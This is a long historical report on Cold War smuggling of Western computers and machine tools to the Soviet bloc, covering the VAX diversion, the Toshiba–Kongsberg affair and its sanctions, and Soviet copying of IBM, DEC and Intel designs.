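In 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers, made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation, with related equipment and software. The VAX was a powerful minicomputer that Soviet engineers could use to design chips. Pentagon officials also listed military uses such as simulating missile flights and directing anti-aircraft guns.

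Mueller's front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the computers in the United States. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the computers went first to South Africa, then to West Germany and Sweden, the last stop before the Soviet Union. Each stop made the shipment look more like ordinary trade between Western companies.

West German and Swedish customs officers seized part of the equipment in late 1983 and early 1984, just before it was due to leave for the Soviet Union. In December Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, publicly displayed captured equipment. But Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official responsible for technology controls, told the magazine that customs officers had recovered only seven of the 15 containers. The magazine reported that the equipment that got through had saved the Soviet Union five years of research in several fields. That estimate is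 hard to credit without knowing what the missing containers held, and Bryen's office was campaigning for stricter controls at the time.

In December 1984, Mueller was still free and working from the Soviet side of the Iron Curtain. The authorities had stopped part of one delivery, but he could still do business with his customers.

### Where enforcement failed

In 1976, US officials had described the weaknesses that these dealers exploited in a draft review of export enforcement, which the CIA kept in its file on Soviet collection. Of the 51 investigations they reviewed, 46 involved goods that were on CoCom's list and ultimately bound for one or more communist countries. These goods were worth about $9.5 million in total, less than Bruchhausen's network alone would spend over the next four years. Most of the cases involved computers, other electronic equipment or machinery such as chipmaking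 equipment.

According to the review, nearly 80 percent of the cases involved illegal acts in Western Europe. The reviewers' own table suggests that this may be a share of violations outside the United States, since it lists 58 of those and places 46 of them, or 79 percent, in Western Europe. Either way, it shows where the goods were escaping:

| Place | Violations outside the United States |
|---|---|
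| West Germany | 17 |
| Switzerland | 8 |
| Britain | 7 |
| Canada | 6 |
| Austria | 4 |
| Hong Kong | 3 |
| Eleven other places | 13 |

Neutral countries played a smaller part in diverting goods to the Soviet bloc than their reputation suggested. Switzerland and Austria together had 12 violations, while America's CoCom partners had 39. One reason is that American firms sold far more to West Germany and Britain than to the neutral countries, so there were more goods to divert from those two countries.

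In most diversions, the goods left the United States with a valid licence and someone in Europe illegally resold them later, so checking the papers at an American port would have revealed nothing wrong. American investigators then depended on the local authorities. The reviewers complained that other CoCom members enforced the rules less strictly and investigated slowly. Those members also often withheld information while a case was open and would not let American agents run parallel investigations on their territory. Only five of the 51 cases had ended in formal action, and these took an average of almost 14 months.

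The reviewers thought it unrealistic to expect the allies to agree on stronger enforcement. They recommended a committee to make sure intelligence agencies collected information investigators could use. Secrecy rules kept some existing intelligence from investigators.

Bruchhausen's network also showed how weak export inspection was in the United States. His shipments lacked proper licences, so American inspectors could in principle have stopped them before they left. But in 1982 the Commerce Department had only five or six export inspectors for the whole country, five of them at Kennedy Airport in New York. Senate investigators found that in fiscal year 1981 the inspectors checked 230,000 of about nine million export declarations (about 2.6 percent). At that rate they would have seen the papers for about eight of CTC's 300 shipments, and those papers described chipmaking machines as meters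 or furnaces.

The department had about eight investigators at its headquarters and a backlog of at least 200 cases. It usually responded to an alleged violation with a warning letter. One of its agents told the Senate staff that the KGB could not have organised the office to serve Moscow better. The staff who collected these complaints thought the department cared too much about promoting trade, and some senators wanted to take export controls away from it. But the department's handling of the two anonymous letters supports their criticism.

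### The tightening after 1981

The Farewell documents and the Bruchhausen case gave the Reagan administration strong arguments for tougher enforcement. In late 1981 the Customs Service began Operation Exodus to find and seize illegal exports of technology. CoCom's members added selected items to their lists, and several governments warned companies about Soviet methods and put more effort into counterintelligence. Twenty-five countries expelled a total of 141 Soviet officials in 1983, many of whom held posts connected with foreign trade.

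American prosecutors also pursued smaller dealers. A jury convicted a Virginia man on ten counts connected with shipping chips and other electronic components to Austria (Tan, 1983, *Jury Convicts Exporter of Sensitive Items*). Prosecutors only suspected that the parts might have gone on to the Soviet bloc, but exporting them without permission was illegal regardless of where they ended up.

The allies helped more than the 1976 reviewers had expected. German customs officers worked with American agents on the Bruchhausen case in 1980, and the German and Swedish authorities seized the equipment in the VAX case. Sweden's help was especially valuable because Sweden had no duty to enforce CoCom's rules.

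The effect on Soviet supplies is much less certain. Collectors met only a third of the VPK's requests, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense took as a strong sign that Western controls and security measures worked. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many requests the collectors would have met without those measures. The same paper reports that collectors met about 50 percent more requests in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s, but this does not show that the new measures failed. Vetrov's documents ended in early 1982, when Operation Exodus was only a few months old, so US officials probably knew more about the problem than about the results of their response.

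Dealers also seemed to be adapting. Most diversions still went through Europe in 1985, but a growing number went through Asia. Bryen expected the Soviet Union to find it harder to buy complete systems and to rely more on spies, who usually delivered less than smugglers did.

Stricter enforcement probably raised the cost of smuggling. A dealer who feared arrest needed more front companies and a longer route, and would charge for the risk. Soviet buyers could afford this for a few important machines, but less easily for the hundreds of furnaces and testers that a chip industry needed. They kept trying, and in 1988 American investigators broke up an attempt to smuggle a newer computer, the VAX 8800, to the Soviet bloc.

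## What happened in the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair?

Unlike smugglers such as Bruchhausen, who hid where their goods were going, the two established manufacturers in the best-known breach of CoCom's rules hid what their goods could do. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union eight large machines for cutting ships' propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled at least four of them. Both firms told their governments that the equipment was much simpler than it was. When the sale became public in 1987, American officials said it had made Soviet submarines quieter, and Congress punished both companies.

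### The Soviet order

In autumn 1979 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. Wako's representative in Moscow, Hitori Kumagai, found Toshiba Machine, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. The electronics group Toshiba Corporation owned just over half of Toshiba Machine.

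The two sides agreed on four MBP-110 machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed at least 100 tonnes and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. Wako's trade with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of Japanese export officials, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the order.

The Soviet buyers insisted on Kongsberg controllers of a quality that CoCom did not allow. Why they insisted on Kongsberg is unknown, but the company had begun delivering a large order of controllers to a nuclear equipment factory at Volgodonsk in 1978. Kongsberg signed its contract, worth about $2 million, on April 24, 1981. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, counts five contracts in all, including two that paid Wako a finder's fee. The Soviet buyers also got five years of service and spare parts.

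Kongsberg's computer division had rarely made a profit, and its managers feared that the company would close it. Bernard John Green, the British salesman who led its negotiating team, later said that Kongsberg would not have won the order if it had followed CoCom's rules. Toshiba Machine wanted the business too. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists a second sale in April 1983, of four smaller propeller-milling machines for $10.7 million. Many accounts describe only the first sale, so some mention four machines and others eight.

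### What the machines and controllers did

A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool. Each direction in which it can move or turn the tool or workpiece is an axis. A machine that controls two axes at once can follow a curve drawn on a flat plate. With three, the tool can reach any point on a curved surface, but it always points the same way. With five, the tool can also tilt, so it stays at the right angle to the metal as it follows a twisted propeller blade.

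The machines in the second sale had five axes and the MBP-110 had nine. Five are enough to set the position and tilt of one rotating tool, so the MBP-110's other four must have served another purpose, such as moving a second tool.

The numerical controller is the computer that coordinates these movements. It reads a program that describes the blade, calculates where every axis should be at each moment, and sends commands to the motors. If a controller can coordinate only two axes, even a nine-axis machine has to cut a twisted blade in many separate passes, which leave ridges that someone must grind away. The Kongsberg equipment therefore determined what the milling machines could make, though it cost about an eighth as much as they did.

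CoCom therefore restricted controllers as well as machine tools, using technical limits as it did for computers. In 1982 and 1983, firms could sell controllers to the Soviet bloc if the controllers ran two axes at once and had a fixed program, and could ask for permission to sell three-axis models. Kongsberg's main product, the CNC 2000, was programmable, so the company made a restricted version for eastern customers and called it the NC 2000. The controllers it sent to Leningrad were also called NC 2000 but could run nine axes.

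### Why a smoother propeller is quieter

A propeller makes some of its noise through cavitation. Each blade lowers the water pressure on one side, and if the pressure falls far enough, the water turns to vapour and forms bubbles, which make noise when they collapse. A ridge or bump lowers the pressure further at one spot, so a rough blade starts to cavitate at a lower speed than a smooth one.

The blades also produce a steady tone as they pass through the uneven wake behind the hull and fins. On a seven-bladed propeller turning twice a second, a blade meets each disturbance 14 times a second, which produces a 14-hertz tone. Low tones travel a long way under water. Wrubel cites Ira Dyer, a professor of ocean engineering, who said listeners off Virginia could hear a single watt of propeller noise from the Strait of Gibraltar. Designers can soften the tone by sweeping the blades back so that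 each one enters the wake gradually, but a swept blade has a more complicated shape to cut.

### False papers and real deliveries

In May 1981 Toshiba Machine asked Japan's trade ministry, MITI, for permission to export a machine called the TDP 70/110. It said that the machine had two axes and that a civilian electricity plant in Leningrad would use it. The model did not appear in the company's sales brochures. MITI decided on export licences without checks by other ministries, and its inspectors did not question the deceptive application. Wrubel also cites a Japanese newspaper report that a MITI official wrote a memo explaining to Toshiba how to get around the rules.

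In Norway, Green signed papers that described the controllers as the permitted two-axis version. Norwegian and Japanese customs officers lacked the means to check such equipment physically, so both governments relied on what the companies wrote. Norway had particular reason to trust Kongsberg, which was state-owned and the country's leading arms supplier.

The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. Sources give different delivery dates because shipping, installation and software changes took about two years. Shipments began in December 1982. According to King's College London, the yard had installed two of the nine-axis machines by December 1983, and all four five-axis machines were working by late 1984.

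Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the nine-axis machines, and Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to inspect them. Kongsberg's staff also trained the users. The buyers therefore got both the equipment and the kind of personal instruction the Bucy Report had warned about.

### How the sale came to light

Kumagai later lost his job at Wako. He reportedly threatened to reveal the sale unless Toshiba paid him, and when it refused, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said instead that they had deduced what happened from a series of clues. Both accounts may be true, but the letter is better documented.

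Japan was responsible for enforcement but did little with the letter for more than a year. Late in 1986 American officials pressed harder, and two senior Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo to describe the sale in detail. Norway first heard about Kongsberg's part from American delegates in January 1987 and was slow to believe it. Its defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, explained that earlier American accusations against Norwegian firms had turned out to be false alarms.

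In March 1987 Richard Perle, an outgoing assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that two firms from allied countries had badly damaged American security. Newspapers soon identified them. Japanese police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes on April 30, and Norwegian investigators confirmed the American allegations that spring.

Toshiba Corporation hired an American law firm to investigate its subsidiary. The lawyer in charge told The Christian Science Monitor that the highest level of Toshiba Machine had approved the sales. According to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*, the lawyers' report described burned records and whistle-blowers whom the company had silenced. Toshiba Corporation announced that the inquiry had found no sign that the parent company knew of the sales. The finding deserves some caution because the parent had commissioned the inquiry and was trying to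 avoid American sanctions.

### The earlier French sales

Norwegian police then examined 141 Kongsberg controllers sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. In October 1987 they reported that the sales of 112 of them had broken CoCom's rules, all but the 29 NC 2000s that could run only two axes. The figure makes Kongsberg's record look worse than it was. It includes 55 three-axis controllers, which CoCom countries usually licensed if a firm asked. It also includes 32 controllers sold by 1976, for which the police thought the company was not to blame because the rules had been unclear.

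Wicken identifies 17 controllers that gave Soviet industry more capability than CoCom would have accepted. Four were for the nine-axis Toshiba machines. Ten were five-axis models that Kongsberg supplied in the early 1980s for machines made by Forest, a French firm, again giving the Norwegian government false information. The other three were programmable controllers for the factory at Volgodonsk.

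Forest had been selling such machines to the Soviet Union for years. Between 1974 and 1976 Kongsberg supplied programmable controllers for French five-axis milling machines. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard, a yard in Kiev and other places, and most of them cut ship propellers, turbine blades or model propellers. At a CoCom meeting in 1976, American and British officials said that the embargo covered the sale. France disagreed and had never submitted the sale to the committee.

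The Baltic yard could therefore cut propellers on French five-axis machines several years before the first Toshiba machine arrived. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company claimed in its defence that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for making submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine's false papers were still illegal, but the French sales weaken the claim that its machines gave the Soviet Union an entirely new ability.

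Norway also had a reason to draw attention to other countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* described the release of the police report as part of an effort to prevent American sanctions. Most of the controllers in the report had gone to manufacturers elsewhere in Europe, which fitted them to their own machines and re-exported them.

### Did the sale make Soviet submarines quiet?

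Some American politicians claimed that the Leningrad machines alone had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could once hear the submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only 10. The two claims agree if the sound stays within a horizontal layer of water, as it sometimes does in the ocean, because its range then falls in proportion to its power. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions, a twentyfold fall in power cuts a 200-mile range only to about 45 miles.

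The timing is a bigger problem for the claim. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s, and Norway's defence research establishment estimated that their noise halved every three years. At that rate, noise would fall twentyfold in about 13 years without any sudden breakthrough. Norway's chief of defence listed the Oscar and Typhoon classes among the new, quieter submarines. The first Oscar dates from 1981, before Toshiba Machine had shipped any of the machines, and the first Typhoon from 1983, when the yard was still installing them.

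A navy can fit a new propeller to an old submarine, so the dates do not rule out a later improvement. American crews reportedly followed a noisy Soviet submarine to port and found it much quieter when it next went to sea. A better propeller could explain this, but so could work on the submarine's engines or pumps. Many specialists thought that the main source of noise in nuclear submarines was machinery, which the propeller milling machines could not have made quieter.

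According to Wrubel, American officials first thought the nine-axis machines made submarine propellers, but by June 1987 they believed that the five-axis machines made them and that the nine-axis ones made propellers for aircraft carriers. If so, the machines that started the scandal did not make submarine propellers, and the ones that did were not fully in operation until late 1984.

The Soviet navy had another reason to make its submarines quieter. John Walker, an American naval warrant officer, sold secrets to Moscow for 17 years until his arrest in 1985. The Soviet Union learned from him how well the US Navy could track its submarines by their noise. John Lehman, the navy secretary, gave the Walker spy ring much of the blame for the quieter submarines, while Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, emphasised the Toshiba sale. Wrubel combines the two explanations, arguing that Walker's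 warning led Soviet buyers to seek better machine tools.

The strongest evidence that the sale mattered is about how many quiet propellers the Soviet Union could make, rather than how good they were. Soviet researchers had published work on quiet propeller designs by 1974, and American and Norwegian experts apparently agreed that Soviet craftsmen could finish good propellers by hand. American shipyards still did much of this work by hand. But hand finishing was slow, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. Norwegian officials concluded that the Toshiba machines let it make quiet propellers much faster. Their claim is more modest than the American one and fits the evidence better, though the navies kept their best measurements secret.

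The cost estimates are even weaker. A Pentagon official said the US would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to regain its lead, and other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. The US had already spent or budgeted $15 billion for new detection systems between 1983 and 1987, mostly before it confirmed the sale. It would have needed much of this equipment anyway, since Soviet submarines were getting quieter for several reasons.

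### Penalties and new laws in Japan and Norway

The table sets out the penalties for the companies. The American ones, which came later, were more limited than many accounts suggest.

| Company | Consequences at home | American sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | Fine of 2 million yen and a one-year ban on trade with 14 communist countries | Three-year ban on imports and government contracts |
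| Toshiba Corporation | Chairman and president resigned | Three-year ban on government contracts |
| C. Itoh | Three-month ban on machine tool exports to communist countries | Not named in the law |
| Wako Koeki | Letter of warning | Not named in the law |
| Kongsberg Trading | Closed | Three-year ban on imports and government contracts |
| Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | Chief executive replaced and trade with the Warsaw Pact halted | Three-year ban on government contracts |

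In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court gave two Toshiba Machine executives suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year. The company's fine was worth about $16,000, a tiny fraction of what it had earned. The trade ban cost far more, over $100 million by King's College London's estimate.

Norwegian prosecutors had fewer legal options. Breaking CoCom's rules was not in itself a crime in Norway, so they charged Green with giving false information to the trade ministry. The time limit for prosecuting export violations was only two years and ran out in June 1987, a few months after the investigation began. Prosecutors charged three people after a second round of inquiries that autumn.

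Both governments then tightened their laws. The details are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), which the White House circulated while Congress considered its own penalties. In September 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five, which also extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. It let officials ban an offender's exports for up to three years instead of one and extended the controls to services. MITI recruited more examiners and began weekly reviews of sensitive exports.

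Norway proposed a maximum of five years in prison, a ten-year time limit, and controls on services and technology as well as goods. Parliament passed a new export control act that December. The government also planned to add four licensing officers to the about six officials who oversaw export licences.

The changes lasted in Japan. Almost three years after the affair, the National Academies found that the Japanese government seemed committed to a far stricter and more visible export control system than it had ever had. Both governments reformed their controls in response to American pressure and to repair their reputations.

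### The quarrel over trade with Japan

Congress reacted much more strongly to this case than to earlier ones. In June 1987 the House voted 415 to 1 for a proposal to seek compensation from Japan and Norway, and members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn.

Wicken attributes much of this anger to the American trade deficit. Many Americans believed Japan sold freely in the United States while keeping American goods out of its own market. Some members of Congress hoped to use the affair to make Japan import more, while others wanted to protect American industry from Japanese competition. The two groups usually opposed each other, but both could support sanctions on Toshiba.

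The case was also useful to the Pentagon's technology security office, which could cite it as proof that allies did not guard technology carefully. American companies were pressing Congress to loosen export controls, and Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the disclosure had weakened the push for reform.

Trade friction helps explain why Toshiba's consumer products became a target, even though Toshiba Machine had made the sale. But it does not explain everything. Norway faced many of the same threats although it was not an important trade rival, and members of Congress had reason to worry about submarines whatever they thought of Japanese imports.

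### What Congress decided

In June 1987 the Senate approved a ban of two to five years on imports from Toshiba, Kongsberg and their affiliates. Kongsberg sold almost nothing in the United States, but Toshiba had sales of more than $2 billion a year there and about 4,000 American employees. IBM, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and other large companies lobbied against the ban because they bought Toshiba's parts and products. Apple, for instance, depended on Toshiba for a printer.

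The Reagan administration also opposed mandatory sanctions. It argued that they would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate just as Japan and Norway were improving their controls. It had already stopped renewing a Toshiba subsidiary's licence to distribute controlled American goods and had tightened its review of defence contracts with both companies.

The law Congress finally passed, *Public Law 100-418* (1988), banned imports only from Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg Trading and anyone else who had knowingly helped with the sale. The two parent companies were barred from U.S. government contracts for three years but could still sell to American consumers and businesses. The law also exempted existing contracts, spare parts, and components that American manufacturers needed. Some accounts wrongly describe a ban on all Toshiba imports, which the Senate had proposed but which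 did not become law.

President Reagan ordered the sanctions into effect on December 27, 1988, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database. By then the import ban on Kongsberg Trading had little practical effect. Norway had begun closing the company 20 months earlier, and Wicken says it was founded in 1986, five years after Kongsberg signed the contract.

Congress set stricter penalties for future cases. A foreign company that broke CoCom's rules and seriously strengthened Soviet forces would be barred from selling its products to the United States and from US government contracts for two to five years, and so would its parent. The parent could avoid the penalties if it had not known of the violation and its own government had an effective export control system. The US attorney general could also sue the violator for the cost of restoring US military preparedness. These rules gave large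 foreign companies a reason to watch their subsidiaries and to want stronger controls at home.

Toshiba soon faced new accusations. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* reported intelligence claims about further deals, including one in 1987 for an assembly line in East Germany. Congressional sources said American diplomats had stopped it before delivery, and defence officials said they could not prove that any of the other deals had gone through.

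## What did the Soviet bloc gain and lose by copying?

Soviet bloc engineers who obtained a Western computer or chip still had to reproduce it in quantity from local parts. In the late 1960s the bloc's governments chose the American IBM System/360 as the model for their main computers, and they later copied American minicomputers and chips as well. Copying gave them proven designs, a large stock of software and enough equipment for many military projects. It worked better for whole computers than for chips, because engineers could see a chip's circuit by examining it but not the process used to make it.

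### The decision of 1967

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had 26 institutes and design bureaus developing computers and their parts, and more than thirty plants making them, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. But programs written for one line of machines usually did not run on another. The best Soviet computer was the BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's team designed in Moscow. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) ranks it behind only the most powerful Western machines, although it used separate transistors when Western makers were moving to integrated circuits.

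On December 30, 1967, the Soviet leadership passed Resolution 1180/420 to speed up computer production. It provided for more domestic development and new factories as well as foreign licences, and officials went on arguing about which foreign model to follow. The resolution was therefore a less clear-cut choice of foreign designs over Soviet ones than Cappiello suggests. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) tentatively dates the final choice of IBM's design to 1969.

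IBM's 360 suited Soviet planners, who wanted compatible computers across the whole economy, because it was a family of small and large machines that ran the same programs. IBM and its customers had written a great deal of software for it, and several other Western firms had already built successful computers on the same design. The CIA thought avoiding risk mattered even more to the planners than getting the software. The planners also had reason to expect more Western technology, because by 1967 IBM had sold computers from its older 1400 series to four East European countries and Washington was relaxing its controls.

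Lebedev wanted the Soviet Union to design its own computers, and the armed forces regarded a foreign design as a security risk and an embarrassment. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister of the radio industry, was willing to work with foreigners and had negotiated in 1966 with Siemens of West Germany and the British company later called ICL. But he feared that imports would end domestic development, and he warned that the 360 was already out of date. He resigned in 1970, partly because he had lost the argument.

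A partner such as Siemens could have trained Soviet staff and answered their questions, the kind of help that the Bucy Report later ranked near the top. IBM was not a willing partner. According to a Russian paper by Kuzminskiy, Soviet organisations failed to agree a licence for IBM's operating system in 1967, although Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi later obtained one. Kuzminskiy also writes that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the Soviet copying of the IBM 360 a great American victory. Dijkstra was right only if Soviet designers would have done better on their own.

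### How the bloc built Ryad

The new computers were officially the Unified System, or ES, but were commonly known as Ryad ("series"). Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the Soviet project in 1969. The first prototypes appeared in 1971, and production began in 1972. According to Przhijalkovskiy's history of the family for the museum, the Soviet government gave the project high priority and began building four new computer plants.

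A computer's architecture is what a programmer needs to know about it, such as its instructions and the form of its data. Two computers with different circuits can run the same program if their architectures match. Engineers could learn most of the 360's architecture from documents. The CIA concluded that IBM's technical papers, public and confidential, had helped the Ryad designers more than the IBM machines they had acquired and studied.

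The designers then had to make IBM's instructions work on the parts they could get. IBM had built the 360 from hybrid circuits, which combine separate components in one small module. Ryad used integrated circuits modelled on the 7400 series from Texas Instruments, which ran at different speeds from IBM's. Most 360 models carried out each instruction through a microprogram, a stored sequence of smaller steps fitted to the circuits, so IBM's microprograms were almost useless in Ryad. Soviet engineers eventually wrote their own, but they apparently tried IBM's first in the ES-1020, one of the first Ryad models, which may explain its early failures.

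The Soviet bloc could reuse much more of IBM's operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's memory, devices and jobs, but Western experts estimated that adapting them took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. Programmers had to correct many small mismatches with the hardware, and the young ones found the work tedious. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* nevertheless credits the project's success to young programmers, many of them new graduates of Moscow State University and the city's technical institutes. The commands stayed in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

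Quality varied from factory to factory. East Germany built its ES-1040 to nearly Western standards, and it was somewhat faster than the comparable IBM 360/50. The circuits in the larger Soviet ES-1050 ran extremely hot, and some of the machines barely worked for long periods after installation. Its designers had used circuit boards with 12 layers, while American engineers typically used no more than four. The CIA suspected that the Soviet designers had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards but not noticed that American designers had since become less enthusiastic about them.

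The second generation, Ryad-2, followed the IBM 370 more closely. Soviet officials tried and failed to buy a blanket licence for the 370's system software. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into secret microprograms. The bloc had invested so heavily in IBM-compatible computers that it could not easily switch to another design. The CIA expected it to spy on IBM itself to keep up.

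### The copies of DEC machines

In 1974 the bloc began a similar programme for minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes like Ryad. This programme produced the SM series, whose early models were modelled on machines from the American companies Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes how much American software these early models could run. The table compares them with two Ryad models.

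| Copy | American model | Could it run the model's software? |
|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | IBM 360 | Not reliably; a Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program failed |
| ES-1040 | IBM 360 | Yes, including an unmodified IBM operating system |
| SM-1 and SM-2 | Hewlett-Packard 2100 | No |
| SM-3 and SM-4 | DEC PDP-11 | Yes, without modification |

The SM-1 and SM-2 gave their makers a tested design but no access to Hewlett-Packard's programs. *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985), an essay from the files of the American computer scientist John McCarthy, explains why small differences from the original mattered so much. If a program fails on an exact copy, the fault is probably in the program, but on an inexact copy it could also be in the machine, and finding it takes time and skilled people. The essay adds that exact copies let less able engineers do the work.

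The SM-4 was a success by Soviet standards, and in 1981 ten managers and engineers won a state prize for developing it and the SM-3. But the factories could not make many. In 1979 a Soviet official said the production line had yield and reliability problems, and hoped to be making 1,000 SM computers a year by 1982. DEC's customers had almost 100,000 PDP-11s by the end of 1981, which would have taken the Soviet Union about a century to make at 1,000 a year. Other bloc countries also built PDP-11 copies, so the bloc as a whole would have needed less time, but the SM series was the Soviet Union's main minicomputer line.

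Some copies also relied on Western chips. *Soviet PDP-11 Clones* examines a Soviet version of a DEC processor board. Someone had ground the makers' markings off five of its memory chips and handwritten a Soviet part code on them. A sixth chip still had its markings and appears to have come from Inmos, a British company.

The bloc then turned to DEC's more powerful VAX. The first model, released in 1978, needed 23 circuit boards for its processor. The later VAX 11/750 needed only four, so the CIA expected Soviet engineers to find it easier to copy. East Germany made the K 1840, a computer compatible with the first VAX, and in 1986 began work on the K 1820, a copy of the small MicroVAX II. DEC had put the MicroVAX II's processor on a single chip, so East German engineers also had to develop an equivalent chip. They had built about ten prototypes when the project ended in 1990, after currency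 union with West Germany made production uneconomic.

### Copying a chip

Soviet chip copying began with an order that badly underestimated the work. In the early 1960s Boris Malin, a semiconductor specialist, returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, an early integrated circuit from Texas Instruments. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, told Malin and his colleagues to copy it exactly and gave them three months, according to Chris Miller's *Chip War*, quoted in CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025). The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) estimated that by the 1980s a Soviet team needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and start pilot production.

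Copying a chip involved these steps:

1. Engineers opened the package without damaging the silicon and photographed the surface through a microscope. They then removed the chip's layers one at a time and photographed each.
2. They traced the connections, identified the transistors and worked out the circuit diagram. They tested a working sample to check that the diagram was right.
3. They redrew the layout for their own factory, which might not be able to print lines as fine as the original's, and made a new set of masks.
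4. They found a combination of materials, furnace temperatures and timings that produced transistors with the right electrical properties.
5. They made trial batches, looked for the causes of faulty chips and raised the yield, the share of chips that worked.

The photographs were most useful in the first three steps. A chip's layers show where each transistor is, but not how pure the furnace gases were or what engineers adjusted after bad batches.

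Soviet factories had the right circuit diagrams for the chips in Ryad computers but could not match the American manufacturing process. Soviet engineers at first reproduced the Texas Instruments 7400 circuits exactly, then ran into production problems and added a transistor. Some transistors in these circuits are slow to switch off. American makers solved this by adding gold to selected parts of the silicon, which required precise placement. Soviet factories probably lacked that precision, so their designers used the extra transistor to reach a similar speed. The CIA thought they might have borrowed this solution from another American chip.

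Soviet designers also got around weak production by dividing a processor among several simpler chips. Each chip was easier to make, but the computers were bulkier, more expensive and less reliable. The CIA noted that they split up even types of chip that no Western or Japanese firm thought worth splitting.

### Why yield was so difficult

Engineers often estimate yield from the size of a chip and the number of defects on the silicon. If one defect ruins a chip and defects fall at random, then:

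*Y* = *e*^(−*A* × *D*)

Here *Y* is the share of chips that work, *A* is the area of a chip in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose one factory has one defect per square centimetre and another has five. For a chip of 0.2 square centimetres, the first factory's yield is 82 percent and the second's is 37 percent. If the chip doubles in area, the yields fall to 67 percent and 14 percent. The cleaner factory goes from making a little over twice as many working chips to making about five times as many. A country with dirtier factories therefore falls further behind as chips get larger.

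Engineers also learn from volume, because making more chips reveals the main causes of failure sooner. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. It was guessing from fragmentary information, but even the higher figure would have given Soviet engineers far less to learn from. In 1987 the CIA reported an estimate that the Soviet chip industry could make more than ten times as many chips in its existing buildings if it used American equipment and methods.

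The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Soviet engineers copied the design of an acquired Fairchild/Xincom memory tester and saved several hundred man-years of development. The paper warned that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate such savings, although it described the programme's figures as conservative overall. The tester wrote patterns of ones and zeros into a memory chip and read them back to show which cells had failed, but a factory's engineers still had to find out why. The original tester could also help Soviet engineers reverse-engineer other Western chips.

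### How the model moved on

By the time a copy was ready, the American company usually had a newer product. Intel introduced its 8080 microprocessor in 1974. The first Soviet version, the K580, dates from 1978, the year Intel released the more powerful 8086. The Soviet version of the 8086, the K1810, followed in 1983. Older designs stayed in demand for years. In 1990 engineers at Zelenograd, the centre of the Soviet chip industry near Moscow, began developing a copy of the Z80, a 1976 processor, according to CPU Shack's *The Story of the Soviet Z80 Processor*. Soviet makers of home computers wanted it for their copies of the British Sinclair ZX Spectrum and had been buying the chip abroad.

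The Soviet Union could make a new memory chip soon after Intel did, but took much longer to make it cheaply and in large numbers. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR* (2022) reports that Angstrem, a Zelenograd factory, began mass production of a 4-kilobit chip in mid-1975 and released a 16-kilobit chip in 1978, each a year after Intel introduced its own. The CIA reported that supplies of 16-kilobit chips were adequate and of acceptable quality in mid-1980, but in 1987 Soviet factories were still struggling with low yields on 64-kilobit chips.

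East Germany had the same trouble with a more advanced chip. In September 1988 the state-owned company Carl Zeiss Jena presented samples of a one-megabit memory chip to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. American and Japanese companies had made prototypes of such chips by 1984. East Germany had still not mass-produced the chip when the state collapsed.

The Pentagon expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex. Engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master more production steps. Copying software was much easier. The CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor, whereas a novice with one copy of a program could start duplicating it immediately.

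### Why imported technology was slow to spread

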